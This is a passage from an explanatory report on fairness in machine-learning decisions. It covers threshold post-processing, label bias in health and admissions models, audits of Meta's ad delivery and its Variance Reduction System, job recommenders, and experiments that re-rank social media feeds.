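Here d measures how far the real scores are from ideal ones. It is the largest difference between the two sets of scores in the share of people above any threshold, within any group and outcome. If d is 0.01, the error rate after post-processing is at most 2.8 percentage points higher than that of the best fair rule. Cruz and Hardt think modern methods probably get close to ideal scores on tabular data (rows and columns). They did not test images or text.

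Post-processing can fail badly when the model discards information. In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) constructed a case that can be illustrated with 1,000 loan applicants, of whom 500 will repay. Of those who will repay, 475 belong to group 1, and of those who will default, 475 belong to group 0. Payment records are slightly less informative than group membership, correctly indicating the outcome for 450 of each 500.

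A model trained only to make the fewest yes-or-no errors will decide by group alone, because that gives 50 errors and using the payment record gives 100. Everyone in a group then has the same output, so post-processing cannot separate good borrowers from bad ones within it. It can equalize the error rates only by giving everyone the same chance of a loan, which gives 500 errors on average. A model that used only the payment record would have equal error rates and 100 errors.

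Woodworth and colleagues conclude that, in general, developers have to account for discrimination during training. But the failure in their first example depends on the model giving only a yes or no. If it had estimated each applicant's probability of repayment, the payment record would have affected the score, and separate thresholds could have recovered the fair rule. In their second example, even probabilities don't help, because the model is so restricted that it again relies on group alone. A company that plans to post-process should therefore keep the full scores and use a flexible model. Cruz and Hardt found no sign of either problem in their datasets.

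Some newer theory covers decisions with more than two possible outcomes, such as sorting people into four income bands. In *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) developed one method applied during training and another applied afterwards. They proved that both approach the same best trade-off between accuracy and fairness as data and training improve. Combining them usually gave results between those of the two methods alone. The tests included photographs of faces, but the researchers evaluated the two methods separately, so it remains unclear whether thresholds are enough for images.

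### Newer tests

Angelozzi and Arcolezi compared eight fairness methods on four datasets, using synthetic training records designed to protect privacy in place of the real ones. Post-processing tended to give the most stable balance of fairness and accuracy. In-processing preserved accuracy but closed less of the gap between groups, and the pre-processing methods that closed it reduced accuracy. However, post-processing may have had an advantage in the main test because its rules were fitted to real records, while the models learned from synthetic ones.

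*Bias Begins with Data* (2025) reports on 5,440 models from seven fairness methods and a baseline, covering 136 combinations of dataset and protected trait. No method was consistently best, and many interventions changed the results by 0.01 or less. The study compared each method with ordinary logistic regression, so the rankings may partly reflect the quality of the underlying models. The results are still a good reason to test several methods on one's own data.

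Many researchers still favour in-processing. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) states that it typically gives the best trade-off because the model optimizes accuracy and fairness together. *Task-tailored Pre-processing* (2026) reports that two in-processing methods did better than its own pre-processing method, but this comparison does not cover threshold adjustment.

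*Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) poses a more direct challenge. It tested a new in-processing penalty on a standard income dataset. The penalty gave 83.3% accuracy, compared with 80.3% for post-processing, and both had equalized-odds gaps of about 2 points. But the post-processed model also ranked people less accurately, putting a random high earner above a random low earner 84% of the time, compared with 90% for the new method. It may have started from weaker scores, although randomized decisions can also worsen a ranking. Unprocessing both models would help distinguish these explanations.

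Carelessly set thresholds can also make decisions less fair. Narla applied a widely used threshold tool to models for lending, criminal justice, health care and other fields. The tool narrowed the gap in favourable or unfavourable predictions in nine of the 14 cases where the gap initially exceeded 20 points, but widened it in three of the four cases where the gap started below 5 points.

Most of the failures occurred because some groups were very small. One test set contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, so a few decisions could produce a huge gap. When Narla excluded groups with fewer than 30 records, the tool narrowed the gap in 13 of the 14 cases. In the remaining case, the model had almost memorised its training data, and the tool set its thresholds using those same records. The gap rose from 24 to 36 points. When the tool set its thresholds using separate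 records, the gap fell to about 1 point.

Closing a gap doesn't necessarily help anyone. One lending model predicted default 2.8 times as often for borrowers in the lowest income quarter as for those in the highest. The correction tool brought the ratio close to 1 by predicting default for about 40% of borrowers at every income level. Before the correction, the model predicted default for under 4% of borrowers overall, while about 20% actually defaulted. Narla acknowledges that part of this change came from the tool's different definition of accuracy. Still, an audit that reported only the ratio would have counted the correction as a success.

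### Same score, different decision

Group thresholds are legally doubtful because two people with the same score can receive different decisions. In the corrected hiring example, a high scorer from group B is certain to be accepted, while a high scorer from group A has a 68% chance. A low scorer has about an 8% chance in group B and none in group A. The employer does this to reduce unequal results, but a rejected applicant from group A could reasonably call it unequal treatment. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) left gender out of its experimental admissions models because universities probably cannot legally include it in real ones.

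Researchers have therefore developed corrections that do not use a person's recorded group at the moment of decision. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) shows that the best rule of this kind still adjusts the threshold, but according to the probability that the person belongs to each group. In Zhang and colleagues' version for demographic parity, each group contributes this amount to the score for a given decision:

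adjustment = λ × (1 − q/w)

Here q is the estimated probability that the applicant belongs to the group, w is the group's share of the population, and the algorithm chooses λ to close the gap. An applicant whose file looks typical of women would receive a different adjustment from one whose file looks typical of men, even if nobody had recorded either applicant's sex.

In-processing has the same difficulty. Zhang and colleagues' in-processing method aims for the same optimal rule, so a model trained to be fair may also learn to treat people differently according to which group their files resemble. Such a model still gives identical files the same treatment, which may make it easier to defend than explicit group thresholds.

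### The wrong target

All these methods assume that the model is predicting the right thing. If it isn't, equal error rates can hide the harm.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied commercial software that affected millions of people. Health systems use it to find patients who need extra help. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score, because the software predicted health care costs instead of illness. Black patients had less access to care, so less was spent on them than on equally sick white patients. The researchers estimated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

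An ordinary fairness audit could easily have missed this. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) notes that the models predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients.

Suppose a clinic has 100 Black and 100 white patients, and 40 in each group need extra care. Because of unequal access to care, only 15 of those 40 Black patients have high costs, compared with 30 of the 40 white patients. Nobody else has high costs. A model that perfectly predicts high costs selects these 45 people. It makes no errors in either group when measured against costs, so it satisfies equalized odds by that measure. Yet it finds 38% of the Black patients who need extra care, compared with 75% of the white patients who do.

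The clinic could use post-processing to select 30 patients from each group. But the model gives the same low score to the other 85 Black patients, 25 of whom need care. If the clinic chose 15 of the 85 by lot, it would find only four or five of the 25. Real cost predictions are more finely graded, so they would probably do somewhat better than a lottery, but they would still favour expensive patients over sick ones.

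The remedy is to change the prediction target. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* reports that Obermeyer and colleagues showed that predicting a more direct measure of medical need improved both accuracy and equity. Choosing the new target does not necessarily require a very large dataset. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a tool that compared total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions as possible targets. It could identify the least biased one using data from 1,024 patients, about 3% of those available.

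In hiring and university admissions, a better target may not exist. Models in these fields often learn from past human judgments, and if the judges favoured men, the model can learn to do so too. Isley and colleagues studied this problem, called label bias, with 1,112 real applications to a master's program in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. They treated these scores as correct and then added a known bias, raising men's scores and lowering women's by an average of b points. They trained models on text embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent a document.

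The models never received the applicants' gender, but the embeddings revealed it almost perfectly. To measure the resulting bias, the researchers made male and female versions of each application by changing names, pronouns and similar clues. Their theory gives the average advantage of the male version as:

male advantage = −0.64 + 2b × 0.91

If b is 1, the past scores favour men by 2 points, and the model favours the male version of the same application by about 1.2. The −0.64 means that, without any added bias, the model slightly favoured women. Isley and colleagues suggest that the embeddings lacked some relevant information correlated with gender, so the model used gender as a substitute. The same problem might explain why an Amazon hiring tool penalised CVs containing the word "women's", a penalty people usually attribute to biased past decisions.

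Removing names and pronouns did not solve the problem, because other traces of gender often remained. Making the predictions statistically independent of gender would impose demographic parity, which can penalise qualified applicants. Isley and colleagues instead had language models grade each application on hundreds of criteria written by experts, such as past coursework and work experience, and trained the admissions model on those grades. The resulting model selected stronger students and reduced the gap between men and women. However, the researchers tested it on a simple bias they had added themselves, and the biases of real admissions officers may be harder to separate from legitimate judgments.

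## How do recommenders and ad systems discriminate, and what has reduced it?

Unlike an employer, who can in principle accept every qualified applicant, a recommender has only one top position, so moving one candidate, flat or job up the list moves another down. It can therefore treat groups unequally just by how it distributes attention. This may harm the people it ranks, such as candidates on a recruitment site, or the people it serves, such as users who never see an ad for a flat they could afford.

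### How neutral rules produce unequal exposure

Online advertising is the best-studied case. On Meta's platforms, an advertiser picks a target audience, and an automatic auction then decides which ad each person in that audience sees. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that determines the winner:

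total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click the ad. Meta's software makes this prediction and usually sets the bids, within the advertiser's budget.

In an invented example, a landlord bids $5 per click for an ad, and every ad has a quality score of zero. The model predicts that 2% of men and 1.8% of women will click, so the ad is worth 10 cents in the auction for a man and 9 cents for a woman. If the best rival ad is worth 9.5 cents for everyone, the landlord's ad wins every auction for a man and loses every one for a woman. Real rivals vary from one auction to the next, which reduces the effect, but a small difference in predicted clicks can still cause a large difference in who sees the ad.

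Competition from other advertisers can have the same effect even when the predicted click rates are equal. Suppose 2% of both sexes would click, but shops bid more to reach women, so the best rival ad is worth 11 cents for women and 9 cents for men. The landlord's ad again reaches only men. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) cites Lambrecht and Tucker's finding that ads for science and technology jobs, though meant to be gender-neutral, went disproportionately to men because women were more expensive to reach. The paper also points out that groups differ in how often they engage with ads. Where they do, even a perfectly accurate model will favour one group, so better predictions won't close the gap.

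A recommender that learns from past clicks can make an accidental difference permanent. Suppose a recruitment site ranks two equally good candidates by their past clicks, 11 for one and 10 for the other. If 10% of employers click on whoever is first and 5% on whoever is second, the totals after 1,000 more views will be about 111 and 60. The first candidate would then appear nearly twice as popular. If employers' early clicks favoured one group even slightly, the ranking would keep reproducing that preference.

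### Small gaps in score, large gaps in attention

Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, proposed a way to measure this. They give each position in a list a weight for how much attention it gets, commonly 1/log₂(1 + position). A group's exposure is the average weight of its members' positions. Under one of their definitions, a ranking is fair when exposure is proportional to merit:

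exposure of A / merit of A = exposure of B / merit of B

In an invented example, a site ranks six electricians by a score that measures merit.

| Position | Group | Score | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 2 | A | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| 3 | A | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 4 | B | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| 5 | B | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| 6 | B | 0.77 | 0.36 |

Group A's average score is 4% higher than group B's (0.81 against 0.78), but its average exposure is 82% higher (0.71 against 0.39). No single ordering of the list is likely to fix this exactly, so Singh and Joachims vary the order between viewers and calculate the best mix of orderings. The site could show the list above to 53% of viewers and put group B's three electricians first for the other 47%. Each group's average exposure would then be proportional to its average score. The ranking's usefulness, measured as the sum of each electrician's score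 times the attention they receive, would fall by only about 0.5%.

The correction sacrifices little relevance because the scores are so close. But if the scores undervalue group B, exposure in proportion to them will also be too low for group B. Singh and Joachims offer a version that requires equal exposure regardless of the scores, but this can rank weaker candidates above stronger ones when the groups really do differ. Both versions need data on many rankings and on everyone's group, which a filter checking one list at a time wouldn't have.

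### How auditors traced the skew to the platform

The first remedies for ad discrimination focused on what advertisers did. After ProPublica reported in 2016 that advertisers could use Facebook to discriminate, the company promised a system to catch and review ads. Platforms later limited how advertisers could target housing, job and credit ads. Neither measure changed how platforms themselves chose who saw an ad.

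It is hard to prove that this choice causes a skew. If an ad reaches more men than women, there may have been more men online that day, or ads shown to women may have cost more. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2025) explains that auditors therefore run two ads at the same time, for the same audience, and compare who sees each one. Market prices and the mix of people online affect both ads, so a difference in who sees them points to the platform's algorithm. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues introduced this method in 2019 and found that Facebook delivered job and housing ads unequally by gender and race even when the advertiser targeted all groups equally.

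Meta doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people who see an ad, but it does report their locations. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) shows how auditors infer race from these locations. They build an audience from North Carolina's voter records, which list race, and include, for example, only Black voters from around Raleigh and only white voters from around Charlotte. A view in Raleigh then almost certainly comes from a Black user. They repeat the test with the races swapped between the two areas to rule out an effect of the places themselves.

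The 2019 audit became a starting point for the US government's lawsuit against Meta, filed and settled on June 21, 2022. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, the government challenged three practices: encouraging advertisers to target people by protected traits, using those traits to find users who resembled an advertiser's existing audience, and using them to help decide who in the audience would see a housing ad. The Justice Department said these practices both treated people unequally and produced unequal results. Meta denied wrongdoing, as Reuters (2022) reported, and paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum.

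The obligation to change the delivery system mattered far more than the penalty. A 2019 settlement had required Meta to change its tool for finding similar users, but researchers still found demographic bias in the revised version. In 2022 Meta agreed to stop using the revised tool for housing ads and to meet numerical targets for who saw those ads.

### Meta's Variance Reduction System

Meta built the Variance Reduction System (VRS) to meet those targets. The company launched it for American housing ads in January 2023 and extended it to job and credit ads later that year, according to Meta's vice president of civil rights (Austin, 2023, *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*).

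The system first sets a target for each ad. Among people who fit the advertiser's criteria and have recently seen any ad on Meta, it calculates each group's share of all ad impressions (times an ad was shown) in the previous 30 days. If women received 60% of those impressions, the target is 60% women, even if women are only half the audience. Once enough people have seen the ad, the system compares this target with each group's share of the ad's own impressions. Users report their own gender. Meta estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes, and adds random noise to protect privacy.

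The gap between the two is what the settlement calls variance, although it differs from the variance in statistics textbooks:

variance = ½ × Σ |target share − delivered share|

Suppose the target for an ad is 50% men and 50% women, but 70% of its impressions go to men and 30% to women. The variance is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2, or 20%. Out of 1,000 impressions, Meta would have to move 200 from men to women to match the target. A 60/40 split would reduce the variance to 10%, and a 55/45 split would reduce it to 5%.

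To shift the impressions, the system scales the ad's bids up or down in later auctions. A model chooses the direction, using the latest variance and a numerical summary of the person who might see the ad. The model doesn't receive that person's race or gender, though the summary may well reveal them. In the landlord's case, bidding 10% more for users who resemble the women the ad isn't reaching would raise the ad's value for them from 9 cents to 9.9, enough to beat the rival's 9.5.

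The agreement sets the share of housing ads that must stay under each limit, measured over periods of four months:

| Size of ad | Race, 5% limit | Race, 10% limit | Gender, 5% limit | Gender, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 impressions or more | 61.0% | 81.0% | 84.5% | 91.7% |
| 300 impressions or more | 56.8% | 80.1% | 78.3% | 90.2% |

Guidehouse, a consultancy that Meta pays and the Justice Department approved, checks the results. Its first two reports confirmed that Meta had met the standards, according to Austin. But Guidehouse works from summary figures from Meta and runs no test ads of its own.

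### What the outside test found

Imana, Shen and their co-authors ran the first independent test. They ran identical ads in pairs, declaring one as a housing ad, which switches the system on, and leaving the other undeclared. Advertisers must declare real housing ads, so the researchers used ads for other things, including a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. They ran each ad for 24 hours with a $20 budget. Six ads, three audiences and two traits gave 36 pairs.

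The system worked by the settlement's measure. In all 18 pairs that tested race, variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it, and in 15 of them it fell below 5%. Variance by gender was already below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs without the system, so there was less to correct. The researchers couldn't see Meta's targets, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the ads that used the system, which makes those ads look somewhat closer to the target than they might have been. Still, the system brought the racial mix of the audiences for ads as different as golf and hair care much closer together, which would be hard to explain if it had no effect.

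The average ad also reached 9.8% fewer users, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.0%. Meta had in effect made advertisers pay for the correction, and they couldn't see this because Meta doesn't report the changes to their bids.

Some of the equality came from levelling down, which means reducing the favoured group's access without improving anyone else's. The hair-product ad would ordinarily go mostly to Black women. In four of the six pairs for this ad, the system reduced the number of people reached in both groups being compared (Black and white users, or women and men). The settlement does not prevent this because it sets no minimum for the total number of people an ad must reach.

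Imana and colleagues identify two more weaknesses in the settlement's terms. The first is that they count impressions, not people. If the target is a 50/50 gender split, an algorithm that shows a job ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has a variance of zero. The second is that they count every ad equally, however many impressions it gets. Meta must keep variance by race below 10% for 81% of the larger ads, and it could choose which 19% to leave out. To estimate how much this could matter, the researchers used nearly 33,000 political ads, for which Meta publishes figures, and found that the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all impressions. There is no evidence that Meta excluded its biggest advertisers, but it could have done so and still met the target.

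They also tried a simpler method, splitting the $20 budget into four $5 campaigns aimed separately at Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In another 36 comparisons with a single $20 campaign under Meta's system, the split campaigns nearly always reached more people in every group, and so cost less per person.

This shows that Meta's system costs more than it needs to. The comparison was only with that system, so it doesn't show whether equal delivery costs more than ordinary delivery. Splitting a budget equally between groups also doesn't guarantee equal impressions. Most advertisers couldn't split their budgets this way themselves, because they don't know the race of their audience and Meta bars them from targeting housing ads by gender. Meta could do it for them using the estimates it already makes, but it would then be openly assigning money by race and sex, which raises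 the same legal doubts as separate score thresholds for each group.

### Ads beyond the settlement

Meta wasn't legally required to meet the housing targets for job and credit ads, and its system seems to have corrected those ads' delivery much less. When Imana, Shen and their co-authors declared the hair-product ad as a housing ad, 43–44% of the users it reached were Black. When they declared it as a job or credit ad, the figure was 55–60%, close to the 60–65% without correction. They tested only one ad this way, on three audiences, but the results were consistent.

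Education ads fell outside the system. Imana and colleagues audited them between April 2023 and April 2024, after Meta had introduced the system. They paired ads for three for-profit colleges, whose students are disproportionately Black, with ads for three public universities of roughly similar selectivity. The ads used the same neutral wording and no pictures of people. In all six tests, the for-profit college's ad went to a larger share of Black users, and the difference was statistically significant in five. For-profit colleges have a record of poor financial outcomes for their students, so steering people towards them can do harm.

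The gap grew when the researchers used the colleges' own ads, which showed students' faces. For Strayer University and Colorado State University, it rose from 7 percentage points in one neutral test to 11 in a test with the real ads. In another comparison, 52% of the people who saw an ad for DeVry University were Black, versus 44% for the public university's ad. A college that wanted a racially balanced audience might therefore not get one and might never find out.

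Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, writes that Meta's system corrects only for race and gender. It doesn't correct for disability or national origin, or for a skew that affects only people with a combination of traits, such as Black women.

Court oversight of the housing system was due to end on June 27, 2026, the date set in Docket Alarm's *Letter to the Hon. John G. Koeltl* (2023). It is unclear whether Meta has kept the system running since. In May 2026, Meta's rules still limited targeting by age, gender and ZIP code for housing, job and financial ads, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policies. But those rules only restrict the audience advertisers can choose, and the audits found skewed delivery even when advertisers had chosen a balanced one. If Meta switched the system off, advertisers would see no sign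 in their accounts, so outside auditors would have to run new paired tests to find out.

### Missing and mistaken labels

All of these corrections depend on knowing who belongs to which group, but platforms often guess or don't know. Wrong guesses make discrimination look smaller. Suppose one ad goes to an audience that is 60% Black and a paired ad goes to one that is 50% Black, but the method for inferring race mislabels 20% of Black people and 20% of everyone else. The first audience will appear to be 56% Black (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40%) and the second will still appear to be 50% Black, so the measured gap will be 6 points instead of 10. In their study of inferred demographics, Imana and colleagues show that auditors can miss a real skew for this reason, especially when the skew or the sample is small. They developed a correction based on the inference method's known error rates. They also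 say it is unclear whether Meta's system accounts for such errors. If it doesn't, some ads that pass the test for estimated race may fail it for actual race.

People with no label may be left out of the calculation. Meta's formula excludes impressions shown to users of unknown gender, so an ad could be shown to none of them and still have a variance of zero. The problem is greater on search engines, where many people aren't logged in. Corpus and Koenecke note that labels aren't missing at random. People who leave few traces online are more likely to be poor, and non-binary people are less likely to fit the two gender labels that Google assigns.

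Corpus and Koenecke worked with an American state agency that used Google ads to tell people about grants and advice for starting a business. The agency wanted to reach men and women equally, but Google had consistently shown the ads more often to users it labelled male. Splitting the budget between separate campaigns for men and women would have corrected this but excluded users without a gender label. The researchers instead designed a split that included these users, and ran it in January and February 2025. It reduced the skew and cost less than targeting only labelled users, though more than ignoring gender would have.

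### Changing what a job recommender optimises

Correcting delivery does not change the objective. In the landlord's case, the auction would still reward predicted clicks, and the correction would have to keep counteracting that. A platform can also change the objective itself. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (Bied, Caillou and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised experiments that did this with France's public employment service.

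They argue that a job recommender should rank vacancies by how much each one can be expected to improve the user's life, which clicks, applications and hires measure only partly. Their formula for the value of showing someone a vacancy is:

value = p × σ × log(1 + e^(Δ/σ))

p is the chance that an application would succeed, Δ is how much better the job is than one barely worth applying for, and σ measures how much people's tastes vary in ways the recommender can't predict. The table applies the formula to three invented jobs, with σ set to 1.

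| Job | Δ | Chance of being hired (p) | Chance the user applies | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive, hard to get | 2 | 5% | 88% | 0.106 |
| Good, within reach | 1 | 15% | 73% | 0.197 |
| Unattractive, easy to get | −1 | 30% | 27% | 0.094 |

A recommender that ranks jobs by how likely the user is to apply puts the first job on top, and one that ranks them by the user's chance of being hired puts the third on top, but the second job is worth most to the user.

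In the first experiment, job seekers responded better to combinations of two existing recommenders, one based on their stated preferences and one that predicted hiring, than to either one alone. The second experiment added a recommender that predicted applications and another that approximated the formula. Both did substantially better than the original two, especially in clicks and applications. By the researchers' estimate of job seekers' welfare, the approximation came close to the best possible ranking but beat the application-based recommender only modestly. So a recommender trained on the right behaviour, in this case applications, can sometimes do nearly as well as one built to maximise welfare directly.

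These gains are for job seekers in general, and an objective that serves the average user better can still pass on discrimination. Suppose the employer offering the second job hires women half as often as equally qualified men. A woman's chance of success falls from 15% to 7.5%, and the job's value to her falls to 0.098 or less, so the recommender ranks the first job above it for her. That may be sensible advice, because she would probably be rejected. But if the recommender ranks the jobs this way for every woman, fewer women will apply to that employer, and its later hiring records will contain even fewer women for the recommender to learn from.

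## Does ranking for something other than engagement reduce divisive and misleading content?

The French experiments helped job seekers by changing what a recommender ranked for. Social media companies could do the same with their feeds, and researchers have tested several alternatives to engagement ranking on real users. Some made people slightly less hostile towards their political opponents, but there is much less evidence that they left people better informed.

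### Three posts, three orders

The weighted sum that orders a feed can include predicted survey answers as well as predicted engagement. For example, a recommender might have three posts to rank for a user: an insult aimed at a political party, a news report, and a stranger's story about changing her mind. It would predict how likely the user is to like each post, reply to it, and say yes if asked in a survey whether they want more posts like it.

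| | Insult | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 6% | 4% | 8% |
| Chance of a reply | 4% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Chance of a yes in the survey | 20% | 50% | 40% |
| Score if a like counts 1 and a reply 10 | **0.46** | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Score if a like counts 1 and a reply 0 | 0.06 | 0.04 | **0.08** |
| Score if a like counts 1, a reply 10 and a yes 2 | 0.86 | **1.14** | 0.93 |

The insult ranks first under the first set of weights because it provokes replies. If replies are given no weight, the story ranks first. If replies keep their weight but the survey prediction is also counted, the news report ranks first and the insult last. Neither change requires the system to detect insults.

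### What engagement ranking amplifies

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether Twitter's ranking favoured posts like the insult. In February 2023 they collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 users, the first ten the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. Each user then rated both sets in a mixed order.

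Tweets in the algorithmic feed expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations. If anger followed a bell curve, the average tweet in the algorithmic feed would be angrier than about 68% of those in the chronological one. Among political tweets alone, the difference was 0.75 standard deviations. Tweets in the algorithmic feed also contained more hostility towards political opponents (0.24), and users felt worse about the other side after reading them (0.17).

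Milli and colleagues found that users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed (by 0.06), but rated its political tweets lower (by 0.18). The accounts users chose to follow can't fully explain the anger, because the chronological feed drew on the same accounts. But the algorithm had probably influenced some of those choices, so the comparison may understate its effect.

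### Asking people what they want

An obvious remedy is to rank posts by what people say they want to see. Milli and colleagues simulated this by reordering about 20 tweets for each user according to whether the user wanted to see more like them. The top ten were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the ten Twitter's algorithm had picked.

However, most of the improvement came from showing users fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on their own side. Ranking by users' preferences left attacks on the other side about as common as before.

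A small change to how ties were broken largely fixed this. Users could answer only yes, no or indifferent, so many tweets tied. When the researchers ranked tied tweets without hostility first, hostile content fell sharply and users didn't see more from their own side. A real platform would also have far more than 20 tweets to choose from, including more civil ones from political opponents.

At a workshop reported by Cunningham and colleagues and summarised by Milli and colleagues, 18 experts across seven large platforms agreed that many platforms already predict how users would answer survey questions such as "How interested are you in this post?" and use the predictions in ranking. They also agreed that survey answers usually correlate with "integrity" metrics, which platforms use to track harmful content, and that ranking by these answers can make users more likely to keep using the platform.

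Engagement still dominates ranking, partly because people answer surveys far less often than they click. Another approach is to let users set the objective. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) cites a system that lets people reorder their feeds by 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness.

### Switching the algorithm off

A platform could also drop its ranking formula and show posts in chronological order. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta tried this with some Facebook and Instagram users. Those users saw quite different political content and spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes and polarization did not detectably change. *Opinion dynamics* (2025) describes two related experiments, one that showed people fewer posts from like-minded sources and one that showed them fewer reshared posts. Neither made people's opinions less polarized.

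*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation for these results, which many people took as evidence that ranking matters little for politics. In the summer of 2023, the study randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand.

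Among people who started on the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed moved their political views to the right. For example, 25% of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. Across all the questions on policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. Among people who started on the algorithmic feed, switching to the chronological feed had no comparable effect.

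The likely reason is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in a chronological feed. After the experiment, people who had switched to the algorithm had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who hadn't. The Meta experiments may therefore have removed the algorithm after it had already had its effect. The evidence isn't conclusive, because only about 1,200 participants started on the chronological feed and people who choose that feed may differ in other ways.

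The algorithm also showed much less news. News organisations supplied 27% of the posts in the chronological feed and 11% in the algorithmic one, while political activists supplied 22% and 27% respectively. Showing people less news and more posts from activists is a poor way to keep them informed, even if those posts aren't necessarily false.

Switching the algorithm on or off had no significant effect on affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. A chronological feed therefore can't be relied on to reduce hostility between parties.

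### Moving hostile posts down

A more targeted method keeps the platform's ranking but moves the most hostile posts down. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested this on X in July and August 2024. Participants installed a browser extension that sent their feed to a server before displaying it. A language model then checked each political post for eight warning signs, including partisan animosity, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four signs counted as hostile, and they made up about 11% of the posts participants viewed before the intervention.

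The study lasted ten days, and 1,256 people completed it. The extension changed nothing for the first three days. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts down for some participants and added hostile posts for others. Each group had its own control group, whose posts stayed in their original order.

| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
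| Hostile posts seen, compared with controls | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100 | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.2 to 4.1 | −4.8 to −0.2 |
| Anger while scrolling, on a scale from 0 to 100 | −5.1 | +5.1 |

Both confidence intervals come close to zero, so either result alone would be fairly weak evidence. Together they are more convincing, because two separate experiments found opposite effects of similar size. The study found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. About three-quarters of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

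Piccardi and colleagues compare the 2.1-degree change to reversing about three years of growing hostility between American parties. That comparison makes the effect sound more lasting than the experiment could show, because participants answered the final survey the day after the study ended. By then, the differences in anger and sadness were no longer significant.

### Five new rankings for six months

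Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and longer test in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension changed the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of American adults. The 9,386 participants included a control group with ordinary feeds and five groups with different rankings.

Two of the rankings only reordered posts and comments. They used experimental classifiers from Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity filter, that score a text for other qualities too. Uprank Bridging sorted items by the average of six scores: reasoning, personal story, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic also subtracted penalties:

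score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

Suppose a heartfelt but furious post scores 0.5 for bridging, 0.6 for persuasion (fearmongering, stereotyping, scapegoating and similar rhetoric) and 0.4 for toxicity, while a plainer post scores 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. Ranking by bridging alone puts the furious post first. Subtracting the average of the persuasion and toxicity scores from the bridging score gives the furious post 0 and the plainer post 0.2, so the plainer post ranks first.

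The other three rankings brought in new posts. Diverse Approval replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both average Republicans and average Democrats would find valuable. It scored each post by the lower of the two predictions. This comes closest to strict bridging, which favours content that gets good ratings from people who usually disagree, although the ratings here were a model's predictions, while X's Community Notes uses real ones. Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of the feed, mainly with surprising posts, such as a well-known liberal doubting the benefits of immigration. Add News inserted posts from 95 reliable outlets across the political spectrum, up to 15% of the feed.

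| Ranking | Affective polarization | Reported experience | Minutes a day on Facebook | Minutes a day on X | News knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | +0.04 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.03 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.02 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† | −0.02 |
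| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.09 |

The effects on polarization, experience and knowledge are in standard deviations, and † marks results that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

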